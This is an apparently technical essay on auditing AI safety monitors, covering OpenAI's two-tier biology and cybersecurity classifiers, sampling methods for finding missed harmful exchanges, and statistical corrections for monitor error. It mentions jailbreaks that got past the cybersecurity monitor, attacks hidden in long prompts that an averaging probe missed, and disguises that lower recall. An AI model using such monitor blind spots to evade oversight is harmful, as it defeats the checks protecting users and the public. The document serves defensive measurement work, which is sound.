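OpenAI's monitors for biology and cybersecurity reduce the problem by giving the fast first-stage classifiers the easier task of recognizing only the topic. A user can word a request for help with a pathogen so that its purpose looks innocent, but it is harder to disguise that the request concerns biology. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also runs topical classifiers on activations alongside the older text classifiers, and a flag from any of them is enough to escalate. This "either" rule is practical within the first tier because a false alarm there leads only to a second look.

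The second tier is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It decides which category in a written list of threats a response falls under, if any, and blocks the response if that category is high-risk. It is not necessarily more accurate than a good classifier. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

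The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 gives the recall of the two tiers working together, without a separate figure for either.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The cascade's recall is the product of the two tiers' recalls, so neither tier's recall can be lower than the combined figure. On cybersecurity, the topical classifiers therefore escalated at least 80.6% of the harmful test cases, and the reasoning model flagged at least 80.6% of the harmful cases it received. The combined figure doesn't show which tier missed the other 19.4%. The misses could all be the reasoning model's, in which case a better one could recover them, or they could all be cases the classifiers never escalated, which a better reasoning model would not help with. A developer could distinguish these possibilities by publishing the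 share of harmful test cases that reached the second tier.

The table also suggests that checking both the prompt and the answer helped much less in cybersecurity than in biology. This assumes that "overall" means the system flagged at least one of the two. If misses on prompts and answers were independent, overall recall would be about 99% for biology and 95% for cybersecurity. The actual figure for cybersecurity was only 80.6%, less than one point above recall on answers alone, so the system had also missed the prompt in nearly every case where it missed the answer.

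These percentages come from a deliberately difficult set that includes borderline cases from real traffic, cases that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. Recall may well be higher on everyday harmful requests, and it may be much lower against determined attackers. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many different requests) for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the second tier's reasoning and the classifiers' labels while they worked, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to block these attacks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

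## Choosing which cases the judge should label

To learn how many harmful inputs the monitor in a cascade's first stage misses, a developer has to send the judge some of the inputs that the monitor did not flag. There are far too many to send them all, but statisticians have good methods for choosing a few thousand, and the choice greatly affects how much the developer learns from the labels. Even the best methods work poorly when harmful inputs are very rare and the monitor scores them as clearly safe.

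### Verification bias

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 200 of them harmful. The monitor flags 5,000 exchanges, including 160 of the harmful ones, and misses the other 40, so its recall is 80%. If the judge reads only flagged exchanges, the only harmful exchanges in the developer's records will be the 160 that the monitor flagged. Recall computed from those records is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the monitor had missed 4,000 harmful exchanges instead of 40.

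Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors mostly perform biopsies on patients whose screening test was abnormal, so they seldom find the cancers the test missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positives makes both a test's recall and its false-positive rate look too high. In the example, all 4,840 harmless exchanges in the records were flagged, which would suggest a false-positive rate of 100% when the true rate is about 0.5%.

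Begg and Greenes studied the problem in 1983 and proposed a correction. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate both with an imaginary screening programme for 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction scales up the biopsy results to cover everyone in each group, which gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. The scan's recall is then 67 of 117, or 57%.

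The correction becomes unstable when few missed cases are found. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, corrected recall would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because the follow-up found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

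### How lawyers check discarded documents

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers often use software to sort collections too large to read. To check for relevant documents that the software missed, they read a random sample of the ones it discarded. This established method is called elusion testing, and the elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

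Recall can be poor even when the elusion rate is low. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), give the example of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. The software discards 900,000, and 5% of those are relevant, so it misses 45,000 relevant documents and recall is 55%. The monitor above has an elusion rate of 0.004%. If it had missed 400 harmful exchanges instead of 40, the rate would be only 0.04%, but recall would be 29%.

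*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points. If the judge found no misses in a sample of 2,399 cases the monitor hadn't flagged, there could still be more than 1,200 misses among all the unflagged cases. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting such margins of error implies that recall is known to the same precision.

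A random sample of discarded items can be used to estimate how many misses there are, but a targeted search is a better way to find them. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) describes a patent case in which one company tested 2,397 of its 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. The other side then proposed a new search term, which matched 28 discarded documents, all of them relevant. Favro, the court-appointed official settling the dispute, thought this raised doubts about the test because none of the 28 had been in the sample. But a properly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, and the two relevant documents in the sample already suggested that the company had discarded somewhere between 60 and 1,800 relevant ones.

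ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* adds that sampling only the discarded pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that reviewers read and rejected. In a cascade, the equivalent is to recheck some exchanges that the monitor escalated but a quick second stage cleared.

### What 10,000 random labels reveal

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 of the 995,000 unflagged exchanges, chosen at random. Each miss has about a 1% chance of being among them, so the probability that the sample contains none of the 40 is

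(1 − 10,000/995,000)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Each miss in the sample stands for 99.5 misses in the traffic, which leaves only a few possible results.

| Misses in the sample | Probability | Estimated misses in traffic | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| One | 27% | 99.5 | 62% |
| Two or more | 6% | 199 or more | 45% or less |

The estimated number of misses is right on average, but no single sample can give an estimated recall near the true 80%. The textbook margin of error is zero when the sample contains no misses, so the "95% interval" would exclude the true value in about two audits out of three.

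A sample with no misses still sets an upper limit on the number of misses. If the judge labels n of N unflagged exchanges, the limit is the largest number of misses for which a sample of that size would contain none at least 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3N/n, which here is 3 × 995,000/10,000, or about 300 misses. After 10,000 labels and no misses, the developer can say only that recall is probably above 35%.

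*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of this limit for algorithms that look for medical events in patient records. Reviewers read the record of every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest. In 162 simulated scenarios, treating the reviewed records as representative of all patients overstated recall by 13 percentage points on average. Accounting for how reviewers chose the records removed nearly all of that error.

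The estimates still varied widely. Tang and colleagues tested the method on 2,503 breast cancer patients whose records staff had read in full, so they knew that the algorithm's recall for recurrence within three years was 63%. When they repeatedly drew samples of 125 unflagged patients, 95% of the recall estimates fell between 45% and 87%. About 4% of those patients had a recurrence, so recurrences were about 200 times as common as harmful exchanges are in the example.

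Tang and colleagues assume that reviewers make no mistakes. But with harm this rare, the judge's false alarms could far outnumber the real misses. If the judge wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless exchanges harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false misses and, on average, 0.4 real ones. The developer would then estimate more than 1,000 misses and a recall of 13%. A human expert should therefore recheck every apparent miss, which is practical because there are so few.

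### Sampling by score

A developer can improve on uniform sampling by using the monitor's scores to choose which exchanges the judge labels. Suppose that 30 of the 40 misses are among the 20,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores, just below the threshold. The developer splits the unflagged traffic into two strata, these 20,000 exchanges and the rest, and has the judge label 5,000 from each. In the high-scoring stratum, the judge reads a quarter of the exchanges and finds seven or eight misses on average, enough for a useful estimate.

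The other 975,000 exchanges contain ten confident misses, and labeling 5,000 of these exchanges will turn up none of the misses 95% of the time. If it turns up none, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 585 misses in that stratum. The developer has learned a lot about misses near the threshold but has a looser upper bound on confident misses than a uniform sample would have given.

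To combine the strata, the developer weights each label by how many exchanges it represents. The general formula is

estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the labelled exchanges, yᵢ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the sampling method selects exchange i. This is inverse-probability weighting. A miss near the threshold has a one-in-four chance of selection, so it counts as four when it appears. A confident miss has a one-in-195 chance, so it counts as 195. In each case the average contribution is one.

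An estimate can be right on average without being close in a typical audit. In 95% of audits, the sample contains no confident misses and the estimate is around 30, which implies a recall of 84%. In nearly all the rest, the sample contains one and the estimate jumps to around 225, which implies a recall of 42%.

### Why every input needs a chance of selection

If πᵢ, the probability of sampling case i, is zero for a miss, that miss can never enter the sample, and weighting can't correct for its absence. Using all 10,000 labels on the high-scoring stratum would produce an estimate close to 30 misses nearly every time. In this example, that happens to be closer to the true 40 than most estimates from the other designs, but the estimate would still be about 30 if the rest of the traffic contained 4,000 misses.

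In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) defend giving up some of this protection. Their method estimates how well a cheap model's scores agree with people's. It draws 20 random subsets and measures how well the cheap model's scores agree with other models' scores on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection. Because the method relies on other models to choose the subset, it offers little protection against misses that all the models share.

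Missing labels can also reduce an input's chance of selection to zero. When preparing test prompts, Karne found that some frontier models refuse to process requests about dangerous biology. If the judge refuses some of the sampled exchanges and the developer drops them, the audit may lose the most harmful ones, which would make recall look too high. Tang and colleagues simulated a mild form of selective review, in which the odds of being reviewed were 1.2 times as high for patients with the disease as for other patients with similar risk scores. Even this biased the recall estimates and made their intervals less reliable. A human expert should label the exchanges the judge refuses.

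### Dividing the labels between strata

For a fixed number of labels, Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of the estimated total. It gives stratum h a number of labels proportional to

Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)),

where Nₕ is the stratum's size and pₕ is its miss rate. When misses are rare, this is close to the square root of the stratum's size times its number of misses. For the high-scoring stratum that is √(20,000 × 30) ≈ 775, and for the rest it is √(975,000 × 10) ≈ 3,122.

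| Design | Labels, high-scoring stratum | Labels, the rest | Standard error of estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 200 | about 9,800 | 63 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 45 |
| Neyman | about 2,000 | about 8,000 | 38 |

Neyman allocation puts four fifths of the labels in the stratum with a quarter of the misses, because that stratum is so large that each miss found there changes the estimate a lot. Even so, the standard error of 38 is almost as large as the true number of misses. With harm this rare, no split of 10,000 labels between these two strata can measure recall well.

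The formula also needs the miss rates that the developer is trying to estimate. A common solution is to label a small pilot sample first, but if the pilot finds no misses in a stratum, the formula gives that stratum no more labels. Tang and colleagues avoid this by estimating each stratum's miss rate from the pilot as (misses + ½) / (labels + 1). Suppose the judge labels 1,000 exchanges from each stratum and finds two misses in the stratum near the threshold and none in the other. The unadjusted formula would assign all the remaining labels to the stratum near the threshold, whereas the adjusted one assigns about 96% of them to the other stratum.

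The gains from Neyman allocation can be small. When misses were strongly concentrated in certain strata, it reduced errors in Tang and colleagues' simulations by only about 4% compared with simple random sampling. It did not consistently help on the breast cancer records.

A bad split of labels between groups can do more damage. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the confidence the model reported, then estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. Giving every group the same number of labels gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.5, and Neyman allocation with the true error rates reached 2.4. The equal split did badly because it put many labels in very small groups. In the monitor example, an equal split beats proportional allocation because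 one small stratum contains most of the misses. The model's confidence was often badly calibrated, but the estimates were still valid because confidence only determined the groups.

A pilot can also show whether flagged or unflagged inputs need more labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of labels that a Qwen model gave to LinkedIn records. In a pilot of 350 records, misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the study's results (90% interval 58% to 99%), so the method assigns the next labels to unflagged records. But small pilots can be wrong. In one synthetic test, misses caused 12% of the bias, while the estimate from a pilot of 400 was 45%.

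### Importance sampling

Stratified sampling gives every exchange in a stratum the same chance of selection. Importance sampling gives each exchange its own probability of selection, usually based on a score, and then weights its label by the inverse of that probability. Ideally, the sample would contain only the monitor's errors, but the developer doesn't know which exchanges those are before the audit.

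The more the developer trusts the monitor's score, the more closely the sampling probabilities should follow it. A common choice is to make them proportional to the score raised to a power α. With α = 1, an exchange that the monitor scores 0.001 is 100 times less likely to enter the sample than one it scores 0.1. With α = 0.25, it is only about three times less likely, so the sample has a better chance of including exchanges that the monitor wrongly scored near zero.

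Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two approaches. They give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, because Neyman allocation needs error rates that are unknown before labelling. Within each stratum they select inputs by score. The estimated error rate is

Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ zᵢ × (1/Nⱼ) / qᵢ,

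where stratum j has a share wⱼ of the traffic, Nⱼ inputs and nⱼ labels. The inner sum runs over the labelled inputs in that stratum, zᵢ is 1 if the classifier got input i wrong, and qᵢ is the input's chance of selection on each draw.

They tested the method on six datasets with known labels. The last three columns below show how many times smaller the mean squared error was than with random sampling, so a value of 2 means the method would need half as many labels for the same precision.

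| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

On the proprietary data, 500 well-chosen labels were about as informative as 3,200 random ones. The combination also did better than random sampling on the breast cancer data, where importance sampling alone did slightly worse. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone did better than the combination, by 3.44 to 2.20. The largest gains came where errors were rare and the score predicted them well. But all of these datasets have error rates of at least 0.44%, about 100 times the monitor's miss rate in unflagged traffic.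 They also don't include confident misses by a safety monitor, which the score would predict poorly.

### Simulated audits of toxicity labels

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) is a closer test, in which language models labelled online comments. The models tended to mistake comments addressed to someone for toxic ones, a bias that an audit ought to detect. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it or a similar word four or more times. Replies deep in a conversation address people more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise with depth, while human labels showed a slight fall.

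People had already labelled every comment in the collections, so Yue could hide the labels, reveal only those each sampling method selected, and compare the resulting estimates with the true values. The estimates described how toxicity varies with a comment's depth and a conversation's length. Yue ran 500 audits for each method, number of labels, and combination of labeller and collection. Coverage is the share of audits whose 95% interval contained the true value, so it should be about 95%. The figures in brackets are the worst results for any combination.

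| Method | Coverage, 250 labels | Coverage, 1,000–8,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe (Yue's method) | 94.9% (92%) | 94.9% (92%) |
| Active inference | 94.4% (85%) | 94.9% (82%) |
| Stratified | 93.1% (69%) | 94.8% (89%) |
| Uniform | 90.3% (59%) | 94.2% (80%) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 89.1% (55%) | 93.8% (68%) |

Prediction-powered inference, which the next section explains, used uniform samples here. Uniform samples did worst because a few comments in short conversations strongly affected some estimates, and a small random sample rarely contains those comments. For some combinations, the interval was wrong at least 40% of the time, although the averages look acceptable.

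Threadsafe starts with a pilot and then requests labels in four waves, learning after each wave where its predictions are unreliable. The probability of selecting comment i is roughly proportional to

|bᵢ| × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),

where bᵢ is the comment's weight in the estimate and pᵢ is the predicted probability that people would call it toxic. The method thus concentrates on comments that matter to the result and whose labels are hard to predict. Its intervals were about half as wide as those from uniform sampling, a gain that would otherwise take about four times as many labels.

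Threadsafe takes two precautions against a misleading model. It chooses at least 10% of each wave uniformly at random, so every comment keeps at least a tenth of the chance of being chosen that it would have in a uniform sample. It also pulls predictions towards 0.5 when it has little evidence for them. Removing this second precaution lowered the worst coverage from 92% to 86% without narrowing the intervals.

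Threadsafe's selection probabilities are all known, so a bad labeller can make the audit less precise but can't bias the estimates of how toxicity varies. Yue tested this with labellers built to mislead, including one that gave the correct answer near the top of a conversation and the opposite answer further down. Average coverage stayed above 95%. The main reason for caution is that at least 7% of the comments in every collection were toxic, and harmful requests to an AI service may be hundreds of times rarer.

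### Strata that don't depend on the score

To separate confident misses from harmless exchanges, the developer needs some information other than the score.

Unflagged exchanges are often easiest to divide into strata by topic. Suppose 10,000 of them concern dangerous biology, and the judge labels 3,000 of those without finding a miss. That stratum then probably contains no more than eight misses. This limit is much lower than the 300 from 10,000 labels spread over all unflagged traffic, but it covers only the exchanges that the topic classifier recognized, so the developer still has to sample the rest.

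The developer can assign more labels to topics where a miss would do more harm. To estimate the total harm from misses instead of their number, the developer multiplies each topic's Neyman allocation by the harm from one miss. If missing a weapons request does 100 times as much harm as missing a scam, weapons traffic should get 100 times as many labels as scam traffic with the same volume and miss rate.

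Developers can choose cases by length, language or format where the monitor's design or training suggests a weakness. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed almost every attack hidden in a very long prompt, so a developer using a similar probe should sample long prompts separately. The same applies to conversations with many turns, languages that were scarce in training, and records of agents' actions.

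A second monitor of a different kind can find exchanges that the first one wrongly scores as safe. Suppose it flags 3,000 of the 975,000 low-scoring exchanges, including six of the ten confident misses. If the flagged exchanges become a third stratum, Neyman allocation lowers the standard error from 38 to 28 with the same 10,000 labels. It puts only about 470 labels in the new stratum, where they would find one miss on average. Labeling all 3,000 would find all six misses, but it would leave fewer labels for the other strata and raise the standard error to 32. A developer who wants to fix the first monitor might still prefer to label them all.

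Neither monitor catches the other four confident misses. Karne's seven monitors shared many of their misses, so disagreement between monitors will not reveal every weakness. The judge still needs to label a random sample of the remaining traffic. If the second monitor sends some exchanges to the judge in normal operation, those labels need weights based on both monitors' results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of Begg and Greenes' correction for patients whose follow-up depended on several screening tests.

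Developers should define the strata before seeing any labels, so that they can't draw the boundaries around whatever misses turn up. They should also avoid defining too many. Each stratum needs at least two labels for a margin of error, and many more if misses are rare, so dividing traffic by topic, length and language at once can quickly use up the labeling budget.

### Separate samples for retraining and measurement

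The best examples for improving a monitor are seldom a representative sample. For retraining, a developer can use active sampling, which means repeatedly choosing the inputs that seem most likely to improve the monitor. These might be uncertain cases, disagreements with another monitor, or exchanges that resemble a known miss. The developer doesn't need to know each input's probability of being chosen, because nobody will use these labels to estimate a rate.

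Using the same labels to retrain the monitor and estimate its recall can inflate the estimate. Suppose the equal-split audit finds seven misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, which gives an estimate of 28 misses and a recall of 85%. The developer retrains the monitor on the seven, and it now flags those exchanges but still misses the other 33. It misses nothing in the same audit sample, so its estimated recall is 100%, but its true recall has risen only from 80% to 83.5%.

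Ahmadia and colleagues recommend keeping the validation sample separate from any data used to train or tune the system. Choosing a threshold or rewording a prompt counts as tuning, and they advise drawing a new sample if developers looked at the old one while making these decisions. Labels from a finished audit can still go into the training set, as long as developers measure the next version on a fresh sample.

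The people who label the audit sample should not know the monitor's verdicts, which could influence theirs. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest a second pass in which the reviewers see the original verdicts, reconsider any disagreements and log every change. Mixing some flagged exchanges into the audit queue would help keep the first pass blind, because reviewers who know that the monitor passed everything in the queue may expect to find nothing harmful.

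## Correcting the monitor's figures with the judge's labels

The judge's labels on a random sample reveal some of the monitor's misses. A developer can also combine those labels with the monitor's verdicts on all traffic to estimate the total amount of harm, sometimes more precisely than with the labels alone.

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 exchanges and flags 3% of them. The judge labels 1,000 exchanges chosen at random:

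| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 960 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The monitor's figure of 3% is probably too high, because its false flags outnumber its misses. The judge's labels alone give a rate of 2%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. This rate reflects the judge's standard, so it leaves out any harm the judge misses.

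### Two ways to correct a rate

Rogan and Gladen published the older correction in 1978, for medical screening. If θ is the true rate of harm, r the monitor's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of traffic it flags is p = rθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

In the example, r is 10/20 = 0.5 and f is 20/980, or about 0.0204, so θ = (0.03 − 0.0204) / (0.5 − 0.0204) = 0.02.

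Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither recall nor the false-positive rate. It subtracts the monitor's average error on the labelled sample from the share it flags:

θ = p − (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − yᵢ).

Here n is the number of labels, mᵢ is 1 if the monitor flags exchange i, and yᵢ is 1 if the judge labels it harmful. With 20 false flags and ten misses, the monitor flags ten more exchanges per 1,000 than the judge does, an excess of one percentage point. Subtracting this from the monitor's 3% gives a corrected rate of 2%.

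Both corrections give an estimate of 2%, but neither is as precise as the judge's labels alone. The margin of error is about 1.1 points for prediction-powered inference and 2.0 for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is so uncertain because most flags are false, which makes it very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 2.5% instead of 2.04%, a difference of about one standard error, the estimated rate of harm would fall from 2% to 1.1%.

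Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples from the same traffic, prediction-powered inference never has higher variance than Rogan–Gladen.

### Why a poor monitor can widen the interval

The variance of the prediction-powered estimate is

p(1 − p)/N + [D − (p − θ)²]/n,

where N is the number of monitor verdicts and D is the rate at which monitor and judge disagree. With 100,000 verdicts the first term is negligible. The judge's labels alone have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n. When harm is rare, the comparison therefore comes down to whether D is smaller than θ.

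In the example, the monitor's labels differ from the judge's on 30 exchanges, but only 20 exchanges are harmful. A monitor that never flagged anything would differ from the judge on only those 20. Prediction-powered inference with that useless monitor would reproduce the estimate from the judge's labels alone, which is more precise than the estimate using the real monitor. The plain method helps only if the monitor makes fewer errors than there are harmful exchanges, which is hard to achieve when harm is rare.

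The tuned version, often called PPI++, avoids most of this problem by giving the monitor's verdicts less weight:

θ = ȳ + λ(p − p′).

Here ȳ is the harmful share of the labelled sample, p′ is the share of that sample that the monitor flags, and λ is the weight. Setting λ to 1 gives essentially the plain method, and setting it to 0 gives the judge's labels alone. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the monitor is biased. The best choice is

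λ = Cov(y, m) / [(1 + n/N) Var(m)],

which is about 0.32 in the example. If the labelled sample had happened to contain 4% flagged exchanges instead of 3%, the estimate would drop by 0.32 points to allow for the unrepresentative sample. The margin of error is 0.8 points, slightly better than the labels alone.

The improvement depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the monitor's and the judge's verdicts. With many monitor verdicts, the tuned estimate is as precise as one from 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels alone. When harm and flags are both rare, ρ² is close to recall times precision. In the example, ρ² is 0.155, so 1,000 labels give the precision of about 1,180. The monitor in the earlier million-exchange example, with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, has a ρ² of about 0.36, so 1,000 labels would give the precision of about 1,550. Without tuning, using that monitor would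 make the interval about 10% wider than using the labels alone.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of labels in advance. To reach a margin of half a point in the example, a developer would need roughly 2,550 labels with the tuned method and 3,010 without the monitor.

In practice the developer has to estimate the weight λ, usually from the same labels, and a small sample can give a bad value. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) pulls the estimate towards a more stable value and does not report results from fewer than 15 labels. The minimum needs to be much higher when harm is rare, because a random sample of 15 will usually contain no harmful cases.

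### When traffic changes but the labels don't

The case for Rogan–Gladen is stronger when a developer wants to reuse old labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the assumptions behind several corrections. Rogan–Gladen requires the monitor's recall and false-positive rate to be the same in the labelled sample and in current traffic, but the prevalence of harm can differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the monitor's average error to stay the same, and that average normally changes with prevalence.

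The table applies the labels from the example to two later months. In one, harm falls to 0.5% and the monitor's error rates stay the same, so it flags 2.28% of traffic. In the other, harm stays at 2% but attackers find a new disguise that cuts recall to 25%, so the monitor flags 2.5%.

| Method | Margin with fresh labels (points) | Estimate when harm falls to 0.5% | Estimate when recall halves and harm stays at 2% |
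|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | 0.9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.0 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.1 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Tuned version | 0.8 | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Only Rogan–Gladen tracks the fall in harm. The tuned version does worse than the plain one because it gives more weight to the old labels. But when the monitor gets worse, Rogan–Gladen has the largest error and shows harm falling by half. The old labels give the right figure in that case only because the amount of harm did not change.

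The Rogan–Gladen formula also works with a test set that has a deliberately high share of harmful examples, which many developers already have. Those examples must be as hard for the monitor to catch as the harmful exchanges in real traffic. If the monitor in the example caught 90% of the harmful examples in a synthetic test set, the formula would give a rate of 1.1% instead of 2%.

A monitor's error rates can also differ between the models it monitors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that grade other models' answers to exam questions. The grader corresponds to the monitor, and the answer key or a human expert corresponds to the judge. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by r − f, the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when grading Gemma 3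 12B.

Such gaps can reverse a comparison between two models. In one biology test, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, sharing error rates eventually gave worse results than not correcting. He recommends reporting r − f for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on a shared correction. A developer who releases a new model therefore shouldn't assume the monitor's old error rates still apply.

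*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes recall and the false-positive rate in the estimate. One version lets these rates vary between kinds of output instead of assuming they are fixed, but someone still has to find out how they vary.

### How many labels a monitor can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. For yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). The tuned version of prediction-powered inference already achieves the best possible precision.

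They also showed that ρ² can't exceed one half if the grader is right no more often than the model it evaluates. Even unlimited verdicts from the grader then at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. For a safety monitor, the evaluated model's accuracy is the share of exchanges that are safe. In the example, 98% of exchanges are safe and the monitor agrees with the judge on 97%, so the limit applies. It also applies to the monitor in the million-exchange example, which is 99.88% accurate on traffic that is 99.9% harmless.

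A better monitor can exceed this limit. If it makes ε times as many errors as there are harmful exchanges, with ε below 1, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. Cutting the labels to a quarter would therefore require at most half as many errors as harmful exchanges. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that means an error rate of at most 0.05% across all traffic.

High agreement with the judge doesn't guarantee that a monitor will reduce the number of judge labels needed. A monitor that flagged 2% of exchanges at random would agree with the judge on about 96% of the traffic in the example, and its overall flag rate would be correct. But its verdicts would carry no information about which exchanges were harmful, so they would save no labels.

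In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues mostly found savings below a factor of two, often well below. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the savings from leading models' yes-or-no grades exceeded that factor only when the model being graded was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts consistently helped. Safety monitors usually produce scores too, so developers should keep those scores instead of recording only whether each exchange crossed the threshold.

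Other studies report worse results, partly because they use Rogan–Gladen. Choi and colleagues compared it with direct human checking for 56 pairs of a grader model and the model it graded. With unlimited automated grades, the correction saved human labels for only six pairs on a text exam and for none on an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its grades would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 usually answered correctly, so a grader could be accurate overall but poor at spotting the wrong answers.

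Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven graders beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, but their method had an advantage on another benchmark with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The tuned method would probably have done better in both studies. When Chen and colleagues used only about 40 to 50 human labels for each of three Chatbot Arena comparisons, Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the plain prediction-powered intervals and 27 to 30 for the tuned ones.

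These results don't justify using the monitor's uncorrected figures. In Chen and colleagues' tests, some uncorrected intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits of the data. Arawjo found that statistical tests on uncorrected grades produce false discoveries even when the grader agrees closely with people. As a rule of thumb, he considers a grader worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The example monitor's ρ² is below 0.2, so the developer would lose little by ignoring its verdicts when estimating the rate of harm.

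### Dividing labels between flagged and unflagged exchanges

A developer can also use the monitor's verdicts to choose which exchanges the judge labels. In the example, a proportional split gives 30 labels to flagged exchanges and 970 to unflagged ones. The expected margin is 0.8 points, the same as for the tuned correction, because both methods use the same information. Neyman allocation gives about 126 labels to flagged exchanges and 874 to unflagged ones, which reduces the margin to 0.7 points.

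In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the same overlap in real data from three collections of human preferences and 19 systems that answer questions with cited evidence. They divided the outputs into ten bins by automatic score, drew labels from each bin in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average. Adding the best linear correction within each bin then reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. They recommend this proportional design as a starting point.

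Splitting the labels unequally between bins can reduce error or greatly increase it. Liu and colleagues tried giving fewer labels to bins where the automatic scores suggested little uncertainty. Across the 19 systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores indicated near-certainty that the answers in the top bin were supported by their evidence, so that bin received five labels instead of 25. People found only 77% of those answers supported. A developer could likewise assign too few labels to cases that a safety monitor confidently but wrongly scores as safe.

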